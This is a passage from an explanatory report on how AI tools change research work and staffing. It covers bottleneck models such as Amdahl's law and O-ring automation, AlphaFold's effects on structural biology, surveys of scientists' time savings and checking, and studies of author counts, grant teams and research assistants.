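When he treats every coverage level between 80 and 100 percent as equally likely, a peak occurs in half of the draws, with a median date of 2028.6. He concludes that no peak occurs below 80 percent. That is slightly too strong, since in 5 percent of his draws a peak requires less than 75 percent coverage, but a peak at that level would be unusual.

So the forecast of 2027 or 2028 depends on labs handing over nearly every task they can. Researchers may keep some tasks because they enjoy them, because a journal or regulator requires a person to do them, or because they don't trust the output. By Fourie's numbers, a lab that keeps a tenth of its codifiable tasks for such reasons has a better than even chance of never shrinking.

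### The fields to watch

Fields with the smallest share of human-only tasks should peak first. To rank them, Fourie chose thirty fields and scored the abstracts of 120 articles in each, all published in 2015 or 2019. Theory, simulation, software and work on existing data scored 0. Work at a bench, in the field, in a clinic or in a workshop scored 1, and articles that combined both kinds of work scored 0.5. The average scores range from 0 in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science to above 0.9 in organic chemistry.

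Seven fields fall below the 7.4 percent threshold, and Fourie proposes watching them for the first declines in team size. Three are branches of mathematics: algebra and number theory, geometry and topology, and statistics and probability. Two are in computer science, one covering theory and the other applications. The other two are statistical physics and political science.

The cut-off is less precise than it looks. Economics, Fourie's own field, comes eighth with a score of 7.5 percent. If one of its 120 articles had scored half a point lower, the average would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points and economics would have made the list. The scores also measure how physical the work is, which may not match how hard it is for AI. Interviewing officials or persuading a ministry to release its files may be harder for AI than statistics, but a political scientist's abstract may hardly mention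 that work.

Fourie therefore attaches dates only to the two fields that scored zero. He expects their teams to stop growing after 2027 if capability alone sets the pace, or after 2028 if adoption lags. He plans to test this in the first half of 2030, using papers up to the end of 2029. He will first check whether AI covers more than 75 percent of codifiable tasks in practice, then look for a peak in the number of authors followed by four consecutive quarters clearly below it.

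This forecast will be hard to test in mathematics. Mathematicians are adopting AI quickly, and Javier Gómez-Serrano estimated in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that he spends about two-thirds of his time using it. But Fortune reported in July 2026 that US federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72 percent, and that doctoral admissions at top research universities were down 15 percent, the second yearly fall in a row. Fewer students and grants could make teams smaller in 2027 even if AI had no effect, and the forecast would then seem to come true for reasons unrelated to AI.

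The number of authors per paper can also fail to show changes in lab employment. Fellowships can keep people in posts that a lab would not fund for the sake of its output, and a lab can grow by running more projects without changing the number of authors on each paper. Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025, as the model predicts for a period when few researchers had adopted the tools.

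### Where the views part

Fourie's model helps to locate the disagreement about research jobs, because each view corresponds to a different assumption about its parts.

Whether teams grow at all depends first on how far demand expands. If AI costs a tenth as much as a human, the elasticity of demand has to be above about 1.1 for them to grow. People who expect fewer researchers think the elasticity of funders' demand is below that level or soon will be, while people who expect more think it is well above it and will stay there for years. At an elasticity of 1.5, slightly below Fourie's range, a team would grow by only about a third before peaking at 78 percent coverage.

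In this model, the long-run result depends heavily on whether 1 percent or 10 percent of a project's tasks need a person, and hardly at all on whether AI can do 60 or 80 percent of them. The disagreement over which tasks stay with people concerns this small part of the work, but studies of what AI can do tend to concentrate on the large codifiable part.

The model treats all team members as interchangeable, so it doesn't settle the separate dispute over who gets the posts. A lab that grows from ten members to 22 could dismiss five programmers and hire 17 people to run experiments. Fourie reports in *AI and the research assistant* (2026) that economics papers disclosing the use of AI credit more research assistants than other papers by the same economist, but the acknowledgements don't show whether the assistants were new graduates or what they learned from the work.

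The last dispute is whether AI will take the new tasks as well. Suppose that checking AI's work takes people a fifth of the time they used to spend doing that work themselves, as in the ten-person lab. With this checking time added to Fourie's formula, and the same *b* and *r*, membership no longer declines. It rises to about four times its original level when AI does all the old tasks, and stays there because that many people are now checking AI's work. If AI also takes over the checking, only the lab's leader remains.

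## Which research tasks still need people

In Fourie's model, the number of people a team keeps depends largely on the few tasks that AI can't do. Those tasks also limit how fast a project can go, however good AI gets at the rest. The best evidence on which tasks these are comes from structural biology, where AI took over most of a well-defined research task in July 2021.

### How much one slow task matters

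Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster. Those 800 hours shrink to 80, but the other 200 stay as they were. The project now takes 280 hours, so it goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 200 hours, so it can never go more than five times faster. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster,

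speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/k)

In 1967, Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

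Extending a tenfold speed-up from 80 to 90 percent of the work does more for the project than making the original 80 percent instant.

In the same calculation, 200 of the 280 hours left after the change, or 71 percent, are work that AI doesn't touch, up from 20 percent before. If everyone in a ten-person lab can do every task, about seven of them now do that work instead of two, and the lab finishes 3.6 times as many projects. But if two of the ten work only at the bench and the other eight only write code, the two can't run any more experiments than before. The lab then finishes the same number of projects unless it hires more people for the bench, and the eight programmers have less than one person's work between them.

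A slow research task protects jobs only if it is slow because it takes people's time. If an ethics committee takes three months to approve a study, the project is delayed, but the lab doesn't need more staff while it waits.

Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the "burden of knowledge", applies this reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs (*a* in the formula above), its productivity at those tasks (*k*) and the strength of the bottlenecks. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how far extra fast work can replace slow work. A chemistry group that simulates a million molecules, for example, may need to make only 20 of them in the lab instead of 200, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that no such replacement is possible.

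Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when no task can stand in for another. If people can move their hours to wherever they help most, a standard formula gives

speed-up = [a × k^(σ−1) + 1 − a]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at zero this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes k^a. The table keeps *a* at 80 percent.

| σ | Speed-up, AI 10 times faster | Speed-up, AI instant | People's time on the tasks AI can't do (AI 10 times faster) |
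|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 5 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 25 | 44% |
| 1 | 6.3 | no limit | 20% |

With a tool that makes its tasks ten times faster, the choice of σ changes the project's overall speed-up by less than a factor of two. With a much better tool, σ determines whether the speed-up is limited to five times, limited to 25 times, or unlimited. People who disagree about what very capable AI would do for science may therefore be disagreeing about the bottlenecks rather than the AI. Laboratory work is probably near the top of the table, because analysis can rarely replace a missing experiment. Jones proposes a measurement programme to link AI benchmarks to the opportunities in particular fields.

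### When one bad task spoils the project

A project can also fail because of a single badly done task. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 O-ring theory on this idea, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In research, good statistics can't make up for contaminated samples.

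In the model in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a project's quality is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and a worker who hands a task to a machine spends the time saved on the remaining tasks. Suppose a project has ten tasks and a researcher does each of them 95 percent as well as possible. The project's quality is then 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If machines do nine of the tasks perfectly, it rises to 95 percent, and probably higher, since the researcher now has ten times as long for the tenth. Raising that task from 95 to 99 percent now adds 4 points to the project's quality instead of 2.5, so careful work on it is worth about 1.6 times as much. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job.

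The machines have to do their tasks well, though. If they did the nine tasks only 90 percent as well as possible, the project would reach 39 percent of its possible quality even with a perfect tenth task, and the lab would get better results by leaving everything to the researcher. So a lab may have good reason to keep people on tasks that AI does much faster but slightly worse. That protection for researchers' work could disappear quickly. Gans and Goldfarb also find that employers may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when the machines improve smoothly.

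Gans and Goldfarb raise a serious objection to forecasting job losses from AI exposure. Exposure measures add up scores task by task, which they conclude overstates displacement when the tasks depend on one another. But their result is about income, which can rise in an occupation that is losing posts, as wages did for the accounting clerks.

The order of the tasks also affects how much of the work AI does. If AI can do four consecutive steps of an analysis, a researcher can check the result once. If each of those steps is followed by one that only a person can do, the researcher has to hand over and check the work four times. Demirer and colleagues report in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered.

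### Structural biology after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does. To find the shape by experiment, a team has to make the protein, purify it and, in the most common method, crystallise it and fire X-rays at it. This takes months or years and costs around $100,000. An American programme tried to do this on an industrial scale from 2000 to 2017, but fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected ended up with a published structure, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026).

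Computer programs predicted protein structures poorly for decades. In a contest that biologists hold every two years, the winning programs rarely averaged above 40 points through 2016, and the assessors regard 90 as equal to an experimental result. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code, along with predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, including almost every human one. A year later its free database covered more than 200 million.

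Because the release was sudden, Hill and Stein could measure its effects. They took their data on experiments from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before a journal will publish it. After removing near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, they had 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024.

Experimenters kept depositing protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period relied on data collected after the release, so experimenters weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published the structures about as often as before. Experimenters also didn't shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, and the average score for the proteins people were solving fell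 by only one point, while the standard deviation was more than ten.

AlphaFold has changed how researchers work out protein structures from X-ray experiments. These experiments produce a pattern of scattered rays, and researchers have to work backwards from it to the protein's shape. The easiest way, called molecular replacement, is to start from the known structure of a similar protein, usually one that shares at least 30 percent of the sequence. Until 2021, that structure had to come from an earlier experiment. Now an AlphaFold prediction can serve as the starting point instead.

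For proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, use of the technique rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half of structures. By the end of the period, researchers who reported their template had used an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins without a close relative in the archive and about a tenth of the others.

Researchers still learn things from experiments that they don't learn from predictions. Hill and Stein cite Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 predicted and experimental structures and found that roughly 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but biologists often want to know its shape when it is bound to a particular drug or sitting in a cell membrane.

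Hill and Stein counted structures and papers, not staff, so the steady number of structures doesn't prove that the number of structural biologists held steady. If templates save time, fewer people could produce the same output. But the saving in people should be small, because templates speed up only the last, computational stage, and making, purifying and crystallising the protein take as long as before. The evidence on hiring concerns the 2018 version of AlphaFold, after which protein-prediction labs run by life scientists recruited computer scientists.

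Hill and Stein give two caveats. Structural biologists, many of them tenured, may keep solving structures because they trained for that work, whether or not each new structure is still worth its cost. Leading journals keep publishing the results, which is evidence against this, though editors and reviewers come from the same community. Experimental work may also decline later, as the models improve and researchers trust them more. If either is true, the stable numbers may reflect habits and tenure more than what the science needs, and a funder with less money could reach a different view.

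Other economists have found shifts within the steady total. Hill and Stein report that Qian (2026) compared proteins within narrow classes and found that experimenters moved away from those AlphaFold predicts very well, especially when few other researchers had a use for the structure. This is what the start of substitution would look like, with people leaving the tasks that AI does best.

Mohnen and Gans's result is hard to reconcile with Qian's. They measured how much of each of about 530,000 proteins AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and compared well-covered proteins with poorly covered ones before and after the release. Deposits rose by 41 percent for fully covered proteins, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and the proteins solved for the first time tended to be close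 relatives of those already solved.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of experiment. In Mohnen and Gans's data, the growth was mostly in structures that show a protein changing shape or attached to another molecule, while structures of new protein families and unfamiliar folds became less common. This suggests that when a tool could predict a protein's basic shape well, experimenters moved on to questions it could not answer, such as how the protein moves. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, so some of that newer work may become easy as well.

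### Research that builds on the structures

AlphaFold could also create work for scientists who use protein structures without solving them. Andrea Pauli's team, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish, knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a sperm protein whose structure nobody had solved, helped the team guess that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that binds to Bouncer. The team confirmed this in experiments published in *Cell* in 2024.

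To find out whether this was typical, Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins in a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. Only about 8 percent had an experimental structure before the AlphaFold release. Scientists learned little from AlphaFold about these proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group for the rest. The comparison group already had 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein, so they compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers. They also left out papers that only report a structure.

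Before AlphaFold's release, research on proteins with solved structures and research on those without grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, depending on how papers covering several proteins are counted, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The effect falls to between 7 and 17 percent if a protein also counts as solved when a fairly distant relative had a known structure. By 2024, papers on the previously unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise.

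These are relative increases, which can happen without any extra research. Suppose 50 of every 100 papers concerned solved proteins and 50 concerned unsolved ones. If scientists switch five papers from the first group to the second, the split becomes 45 to 55, a 22 percent rise in research on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The total is still 100 papers, and the same people could have written them. Hill and Stein's result is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but weak evidence that it created more jobs for them.

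One of the first steps in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of this kind on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise, and drug companies don't publish many of their tests.

Hill and Stein think companies probably need more than a protein's structure before they will pay for binding tests. Somebody first has to establish what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease have increased, so that work may be under way. A shortage of promising proteins is unlikely to be the obstacle, because an American research programme estimates that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act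 on only about 15 percent of them.

In *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), an article from his business school, Hill says that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not noticeably speed it up. He sees this as a chance to move people to the tasks that are still slow. But someone who can crystallise proteins can't necessarily run an animal study, and a lab needs a new grant before it can hire someone who can.

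### Time saved and time spent checking

Unlike AlphaFold, which does one task, chatbots and coding tools are used in most parts of a scientist's work, and the evidence on them comes largely from the companies that sell them. In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group, scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. The researchers recruited the 637 respondents in the United States and Britain through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

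Seven hours is 17.5 percent of a 40-hour week, so a lab where everybody saved that much would need 21 percent more projects to keep its staff fully occupied. But Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking saves about five and a quarter hours, and a lab where everybody did so would need only 15 percent more projects.

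The survey also found work building up where Amdahl's law predicts. In the past two years, 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) also reports that physical experiments or data collection were the main constraint for nearly a quarter of respondents, and for almost a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. The study didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing, but about half of the respondents also said AI steers them towards safer projects.

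OpenAI's researchers studied 1,819 academics who were the company's own customers and found that they followed up on about a third of their requests. All had applied for a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, and their messages date from five weeks in August and September 2026. To protect privacy, only software read and sorted the messages, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), a follow-up counted only if the next research message in the same conversation came within seven days and asked for clarification, checking or revision. The measure misses scientists who check an answer against a textbook or in the lab, and includes those who didn't understand it.

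Liao and colleagues found a rate of 38 percent for writing and 34 percent for research software. Requests for the model to carry out a whole research project on its own made up 0.4 percent of messages. Message counts are a poor basis for comparison, because one such request could replace weeks of work and hundreds of smaller requests. Still, most of these scientists used AI for parts of a project and put the parts together themselves.

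OpenAI also surveyed 251 people in the programme, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was 2.83 for writing research software and 1.35 for managing research. Averaging these ratios overstates how much a project speeds up, for the reason Amdahl gave. If a project's time without AI were split equally between software and management, the simple average would be 2.1, but the project would go only 1.8 times as fast, because management would take up most of the remaining time.

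Both surveys rely on scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, and the estimates are far apart. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means the work would take about 1.2 times as long without AI, compared with 1.9 times in OpenAI's survey. OpenAI's respondents had sought out the tool, and the two surveys asked different questions, but a gap this wide suggests that neither figure is precise. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains altogether, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* ["What 580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal about how scientists use AI"], in the newspaper *China Science Daily*).

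Complaints about checking are probably more reliable than estimates of time saved, since people who like a tool have little reason to exaggerate its faults. About 45 percent of OpenAI's respondents said the time they spend checking and correcting answers is a difficulty. When asked to choose up to three limits on their research, 52 percent chose a lack of time or staff, 44 percent a lack of funding and 25.5 percent the difficulty of validating or reproducing results. So even scientists who use AI heavily say they are short of time or staff, although many also lack the money to hire.

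All of these respondents have research posts, so neither survey can detect cases where a lab decided not to hire an assistant. Direct measurements of output would help. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper, reported large gains at a materials laboratory, but it cannot be used as evidence because MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

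### When checking means running an experiment

The amount of checking needed depends on the field. A computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof against formal rules, and a programmer can run code to test it. To check a predicted protein function, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble that scientists in health and the life sciences spend the largest share of their saved time on validation. He doesn't expect better models to remove this work in the short or medium term, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of the scientific method.

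Researchers in computational fields can go from idea to test without leaving the computer. Their bottlenecks are computing power, the cost of large simulations and good data. Only getting good data takes much of people's time, so a better AI model can still greatly reduce the hours a project takes.

Robots could automate laboratory experiments as language models are automating coding. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual labs run by AI, told Hall that robots can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

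A lab that can test only 20 of its 200 ideas has to choose which ones. One idea may be cheap to test but teach the lab little, while another may be expensive and probably wrong but important if it is right. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and likely value. Someone still has to weigh a likely small result against an unlikely large one, and in most labs that is the principal investigator. The need to choose therefore protects the principal investigator's job more than those of the technicians, students and postdocs who do the testing.

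## Team sizes and research assistants since AI tools arrived

If AI protects principal investigators more than the people who work for them, research teams should be shrinking, mostly by losing junior members. Nobody collects payroll data from laboratories worldwide, so researchers have studied what teams make public: author lists, contribution statements, grant proposals and acknowledgements. Papers that use AI have fewer authors. But grant proposals that involve AI have larger teams, and economists thank more research assistants in papers where they say they used AI.

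### Fewer authors on each paper

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. They trained a language model to recognise, from a paper's title and abstract, whether the research had used AI as a method. Tested against a sample labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

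AI papers had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the gap. Hao and colleagues define junior scientists as those who have never been the last author on a paper, the place that usually goes to the project's leader. AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior authors instead of 2.89 (31 percent fewer) and 3.58 established authors instead of 4.01 (11 percent fewer).

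People who expect fewer junior posts would predict this result, but most of the AI in the study is older than the kind they have in mind. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images, both of which scientists used long before ChatGPT. Teams would rarely mention in an abstract that a chatbot wrote their code, so the comparison group includes papers whose authors used one.

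The two groups of papers also involve different work. A team that runs a neural network over an existing archive of brain scans needs fewer people than the team that recruited the patients and took the scans. Hao and colleagues find that scientists use AI most where data are already plentiful, so the difference in work probably explains some of the gap in team size. They acknowledge that they can't show AI caused the differences they found.

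Fewer authors per paper doesn't have to mean fewer people. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't. Even if their teams were 19 percent smaller, their papers would have 2.4 times as many author places in total, though one person can fill several of those places. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, but the difference in output remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

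In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text in 144,930 articles had been substantially changed by a language model. The articles were published between 2020 and 2025 in the PLoS journals and a group of Nature journals. They flagged a paper if its estimate was higher than those for 95 percent of the papers that the same publisher had released before ChatGPT.

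They then paired each flagged paper with an unflagged one from the same journal and discipline, whose first and last authors had similar records, including the usual size of their earlier teams. The flagged papers had 6.13 authors on average and the others 6.39, or about one fewer author for every four papers. The gap was almost the same in both groups of journals, but the Nature group had only 1,581 pairs, so its gap could be due to chance.

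The flags are unreliable, especially for Nature. The threshold was set so that 5 percent of papers written before ChatGPT would be flagged. If papers written without AI are still flagged at that rate, they could account for up to a fifth of the flagged PLoS papers and nearly half of the flagged Nature papers. Professional editing can also raise a paper's score. Errors like these usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true gap could be larger than 4 percent.

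The flagged papers had slightly younger teams, with an average of 17.6 years since each author's first publication, compared with 18.5 for the others. This and the finding that AI papers have fewer junior authors can both be true, because Zhang and colleagues count years of publishing, while Hao and colleagues look at whether someone has led a project. Hao and colleagues also found that the established scientists on AI papers were younger than usual. For example, if two young scientists write a paper with a chatbot's help and one of them already leads projects, they would lower the average age without adding many juniors.

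Zhang and colleagues cite similar findings from other studies. One found that author teams of non-native English speakers shrank after ChatGPT's release, and another found that single-author papers rebounded in several disciplines. Co-authors who mainly polished the English may be among the first people teams no longer need.

None of these studies observed anyone deciding to leave out a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a randomised experiment at a consumer goods company, comes closer. Professionals there worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. AI also made up for some missing expertise, since research staff who used it stopped favouring technical solutions over commercial ones. The result applies best to developing ideas and writing them up, because proposing a product involves little of what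 a laboratory team does.

### Fewer people on each activity

Author lists don't show who did what, but PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of the sciences, asks authors to report which of 14 standard roles each performed. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) collected these statements from 117,211 multi-author papers published between 2018 and 2025 and grouped the roles into six activities. They compared each later year with 2022, adjusting for the paper's field, team size and the team members' experience. They also extended the 2018–2021 trend to check whether later years departed from it.

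| Activity | Share of the team taking part, 2018–2019 | Change from 2022 to 2025, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 78% | −2.7 |
| Ideas and methods | 67% | −2.6 |
| Coordination | 39% | −1.4 |
| Execution, such as experiments and analysis | 68% | −0.9 |
| Data and coding | 40% | about 0 |

The changes are small. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 points means one fewer person helping with the ideas on about one paper in four. Authors also took on 0.08 fewer activities each than in 2022, when the average was about 3.2.

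In the data and coding row, participation had been rising before 2022, then dipped, and by 2025 was back where it started. This is surprising because scientists report the biggest savings from AI in coding, so participation should have fallen most there if AI were simply replacing the people who write the code. One possible explanation is that AI lets one person do work that used to take two, but also lets people who couldn't program do some of their own analysis, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl call "task opening". The two effects could roughly cancel out.

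Almost all of the change came from new teams, which Bianchini and Coroama define as groups whose exact set of authors had never published together. These teams wrote about 87 percent of the papers. Among established teams, none of the six activities clearly departed from its earlier trend. Established teams wrote far fewer papers, which makes a change harder to detect, but the two kinds of team also differed when compared directly.

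It makes sense that new teams would change first, because researchers who have worked together for years have settled who does what, and dropping somebody would be awkward. A new team can invite fewer people to each part of the work. If jobs followed the same pattern, employers would hire fewer people rather than dismiss staff.

The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group, because ChatGPT became available to all scientists at once. The effects of anything else that changed after 2022 could be mistaken for effects of ChatGPT, and the earlier trend includes the pandemic, when many laboratories closed. Between 2018–2019 and 2024–2025, the number of authors who helped with funding and resources fell by 12 percent, more than for ideas (7 percent) or execution (9 percent). AI should matter least for funding and resources, and Bianchini and Coroama found that the fall began before ChatGPT.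 So something else was already reducing the number of contributors, and it may have affected the other activities too.

The statements also record only whether someone took part. A postdoc who used to spend three months on the analysis and now spends two weeks is still listed as having done it.

### Larger teams in grant proposals

Grant proposals are a closer measure of employment than author lists because they include staff budgets. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied successful and unsuccessful proposals to a large international funding agency. They used keywords and a language model to identify which proposals involved AI and for what purpose, then compared budgets and teams. The AI projects had larger teams, devoted a larger share of their budgets to people and planned a wider range of tasks, with the biggest expansion in developing ideas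 and running experiments. Their publications were only modestly better, and most of the improvement was among the best of them.

This is good evidence that scientists who bring AI into a project do not expect to need fewer people. It is consistent with some labs' decision to hire computer scientists after the first AlphaFold. But ambitious projects may attract both AI and large teams, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of ambition.

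AI projects also tend to get more money. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) examined all 58,746 projects the NIH funded in fiscal year 2025 and classed 9,363 of them as AI projects. The average award was $675,129 for AI projects and $595,135 for the rest. The difference of about $80,000 could pay for much of a junior researcher's post, so it might explain larger teams even if AI hasn't changed how anyone works.

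Larger project teams do not necessarily mean more research jobs, either. At those averages, $100 million pays for 168 ordinary projects or 148 AI projects. If both kinds spent the same share on salaries and paid the same wages, they would employ the same number of people in total. Only the shift of money towards staff would add jobs, and that money would come out of something else, such as equipment.

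Hosseinioun and colleagues interpret their results as a reorganisation of research rather than an immediate gain in efficiency. They add that language models are getting better at the activities that grew, ideas and experiments. The extra people in those teams may therefore be doing work that a later project could give to AI.

### Research assistants in economics

Author lists usually leave out research assistants, who in economics clean data, write code and search the literature, but economists thank them in the acknowledgements. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie used these acknowledgements to count assistants in 56,585 working papers from 24 series, dated January 2015 to October 2026. He also recorded whether the authors reported using AI, and for what.

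The main comparison is between papers by the same economist since 2023, because some economists always have more money for assistants or thank people more readily. It covers about 7,200 papers, 468 of which include a disclosure of AI use. Economists thanked 0.548 more assistants by name on those papers than on their other papers, an increase of two-thirds over the average of 0.83 for papers without a disclosure. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9 extra assistants.

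The increase in assistants thanked came entirely from papers whose authors had used AI for work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. Among those papers, the increase was 0.679. Authors who had used AI only for writing thanked no more assistants than usual. Papers with AI disclosures were also about five pages longer, and seven-tenths of the extra length was in the appendices, where economists put additional checks and descriptions of their data.

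### Two effects on an assistant's hours

Fourie explains this with a short formula. Let *x* be the scope of a paper, meaning how many analyses, datasets and checks it contains, and let *e* be the hours of assistants' work that each unit of scope takes. Total assistant hours are then *h* = *e* × *x*. If AI improves by a small amount, the change in hours is

change in *h* = (change in *e*) × *x* + *e* × (change in *x*)

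AI affects the amount of research assistant time a paper needs in two ways. The displacement effect reduces it, because assistants with AI need less time for each analysis. The scale effect increases it, because economists include more analyses when each one takes less time.

Suppose a paper has 10 analyses that each take an assistant 20 hours, 200 hours in total, and AI cuts the time to 12 hours each. If the economist still wants 10 analyses, the assistant works 120 hours. If the economist wants 17, the assistant works 204 hours, slightly more than before. Economists can easily add robustness checks, but somebody has to decide which ones matter and read the results.

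The formula allows assistants' hours to rise or fall, but Fourie's fuller model makes a large rise unlikely. He assumes that a paper's value grows with the logarithm of 1 + *x*, where *x* is the number of analyses, so each extra analysis adds less than the last. If assistants' time is the only cost and the number of authors stays the same, assistant hours on a paper that starts with 10 analyses can never rise by more than 10 percent, however cheap the analyses become. If the authors' time spent judging the results makes up even a twentieth of the cost of adding an analysis, the hours start to fall. So if the model is right, economists could thank more people on each paper while their assistants work fewer hours in total.

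An assistant thanked on a paper may have done very little for it. Fourie gives the example of a full-time research fellow who spends one year on a single paper and the next year does shorter tasks for three, which triples the number of acknowledgements without adding a job.

### What disclosure leaves out

Authors choose whether to mention AI, and most who use it probably don't. By the second half of 2026, economists disclosed AI on about one paper in five. Bianchini and Coroama cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84 percent of more than 2,400 researchers worldwide said they used AI tools. Many of the papers in Fourie's comparison group must therefore have involved AI too, so he is comparing projects where economists mentioned it with projects where they did not.

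Economists may mention AI only when it contributed substantially, which is more likely on big projects. Big projects also have more research assistants, so papers that mention AI would have larger teams even if AI had no effect on hiring. Comparing papers by the same economist doesn't remove this problem, because one person can write both a short note and a study with six datasets.

Another possibility is that careful authors record both the software and the people who helped them. Fourie can partly rule this out, because economists who disclosed AI only for writing were just as careful and thanked no extra assistants. But there were only 68 such papers, and the margin of error runs from half an assistant fewer to a third of an assistant more. Most of the disclosures also come from a few of the 24 series. Fourie calculates that they carry about as much information as 3.3 equally informative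 series would, so the result could depend on the habits of a few institutions.

Part of the increase also comes from papers that thank more than eight people. Without them, it shrinks by about two-fifths, to roughly a third of an assistant. Disclosing papers were more likely to thank at least one assistant, but that difference disappears once Fourie adjusts for the number of outcomes he tested. The evidence is therefore mainly for longer lists of names, and is much weaker for economists taking on an assistant when they would otherwise have had none.

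The share of papers that thank a research assistant can be measured whether or not authors disclose AI use. In the 23 series run by institutions such as universities and central banks, that share stayed between 27 and 32 percent in every half-year from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. Across all 24 series, the share thanking assistants fell from 28 to 21 percent because more of the papers came from a preprint site whose authors rarely thank anybody. If economists had stopped using assistants on a large scale, the institutional share should have fallen. But it could have held steady even if assistants worked fewer hours or each worked on more papers.

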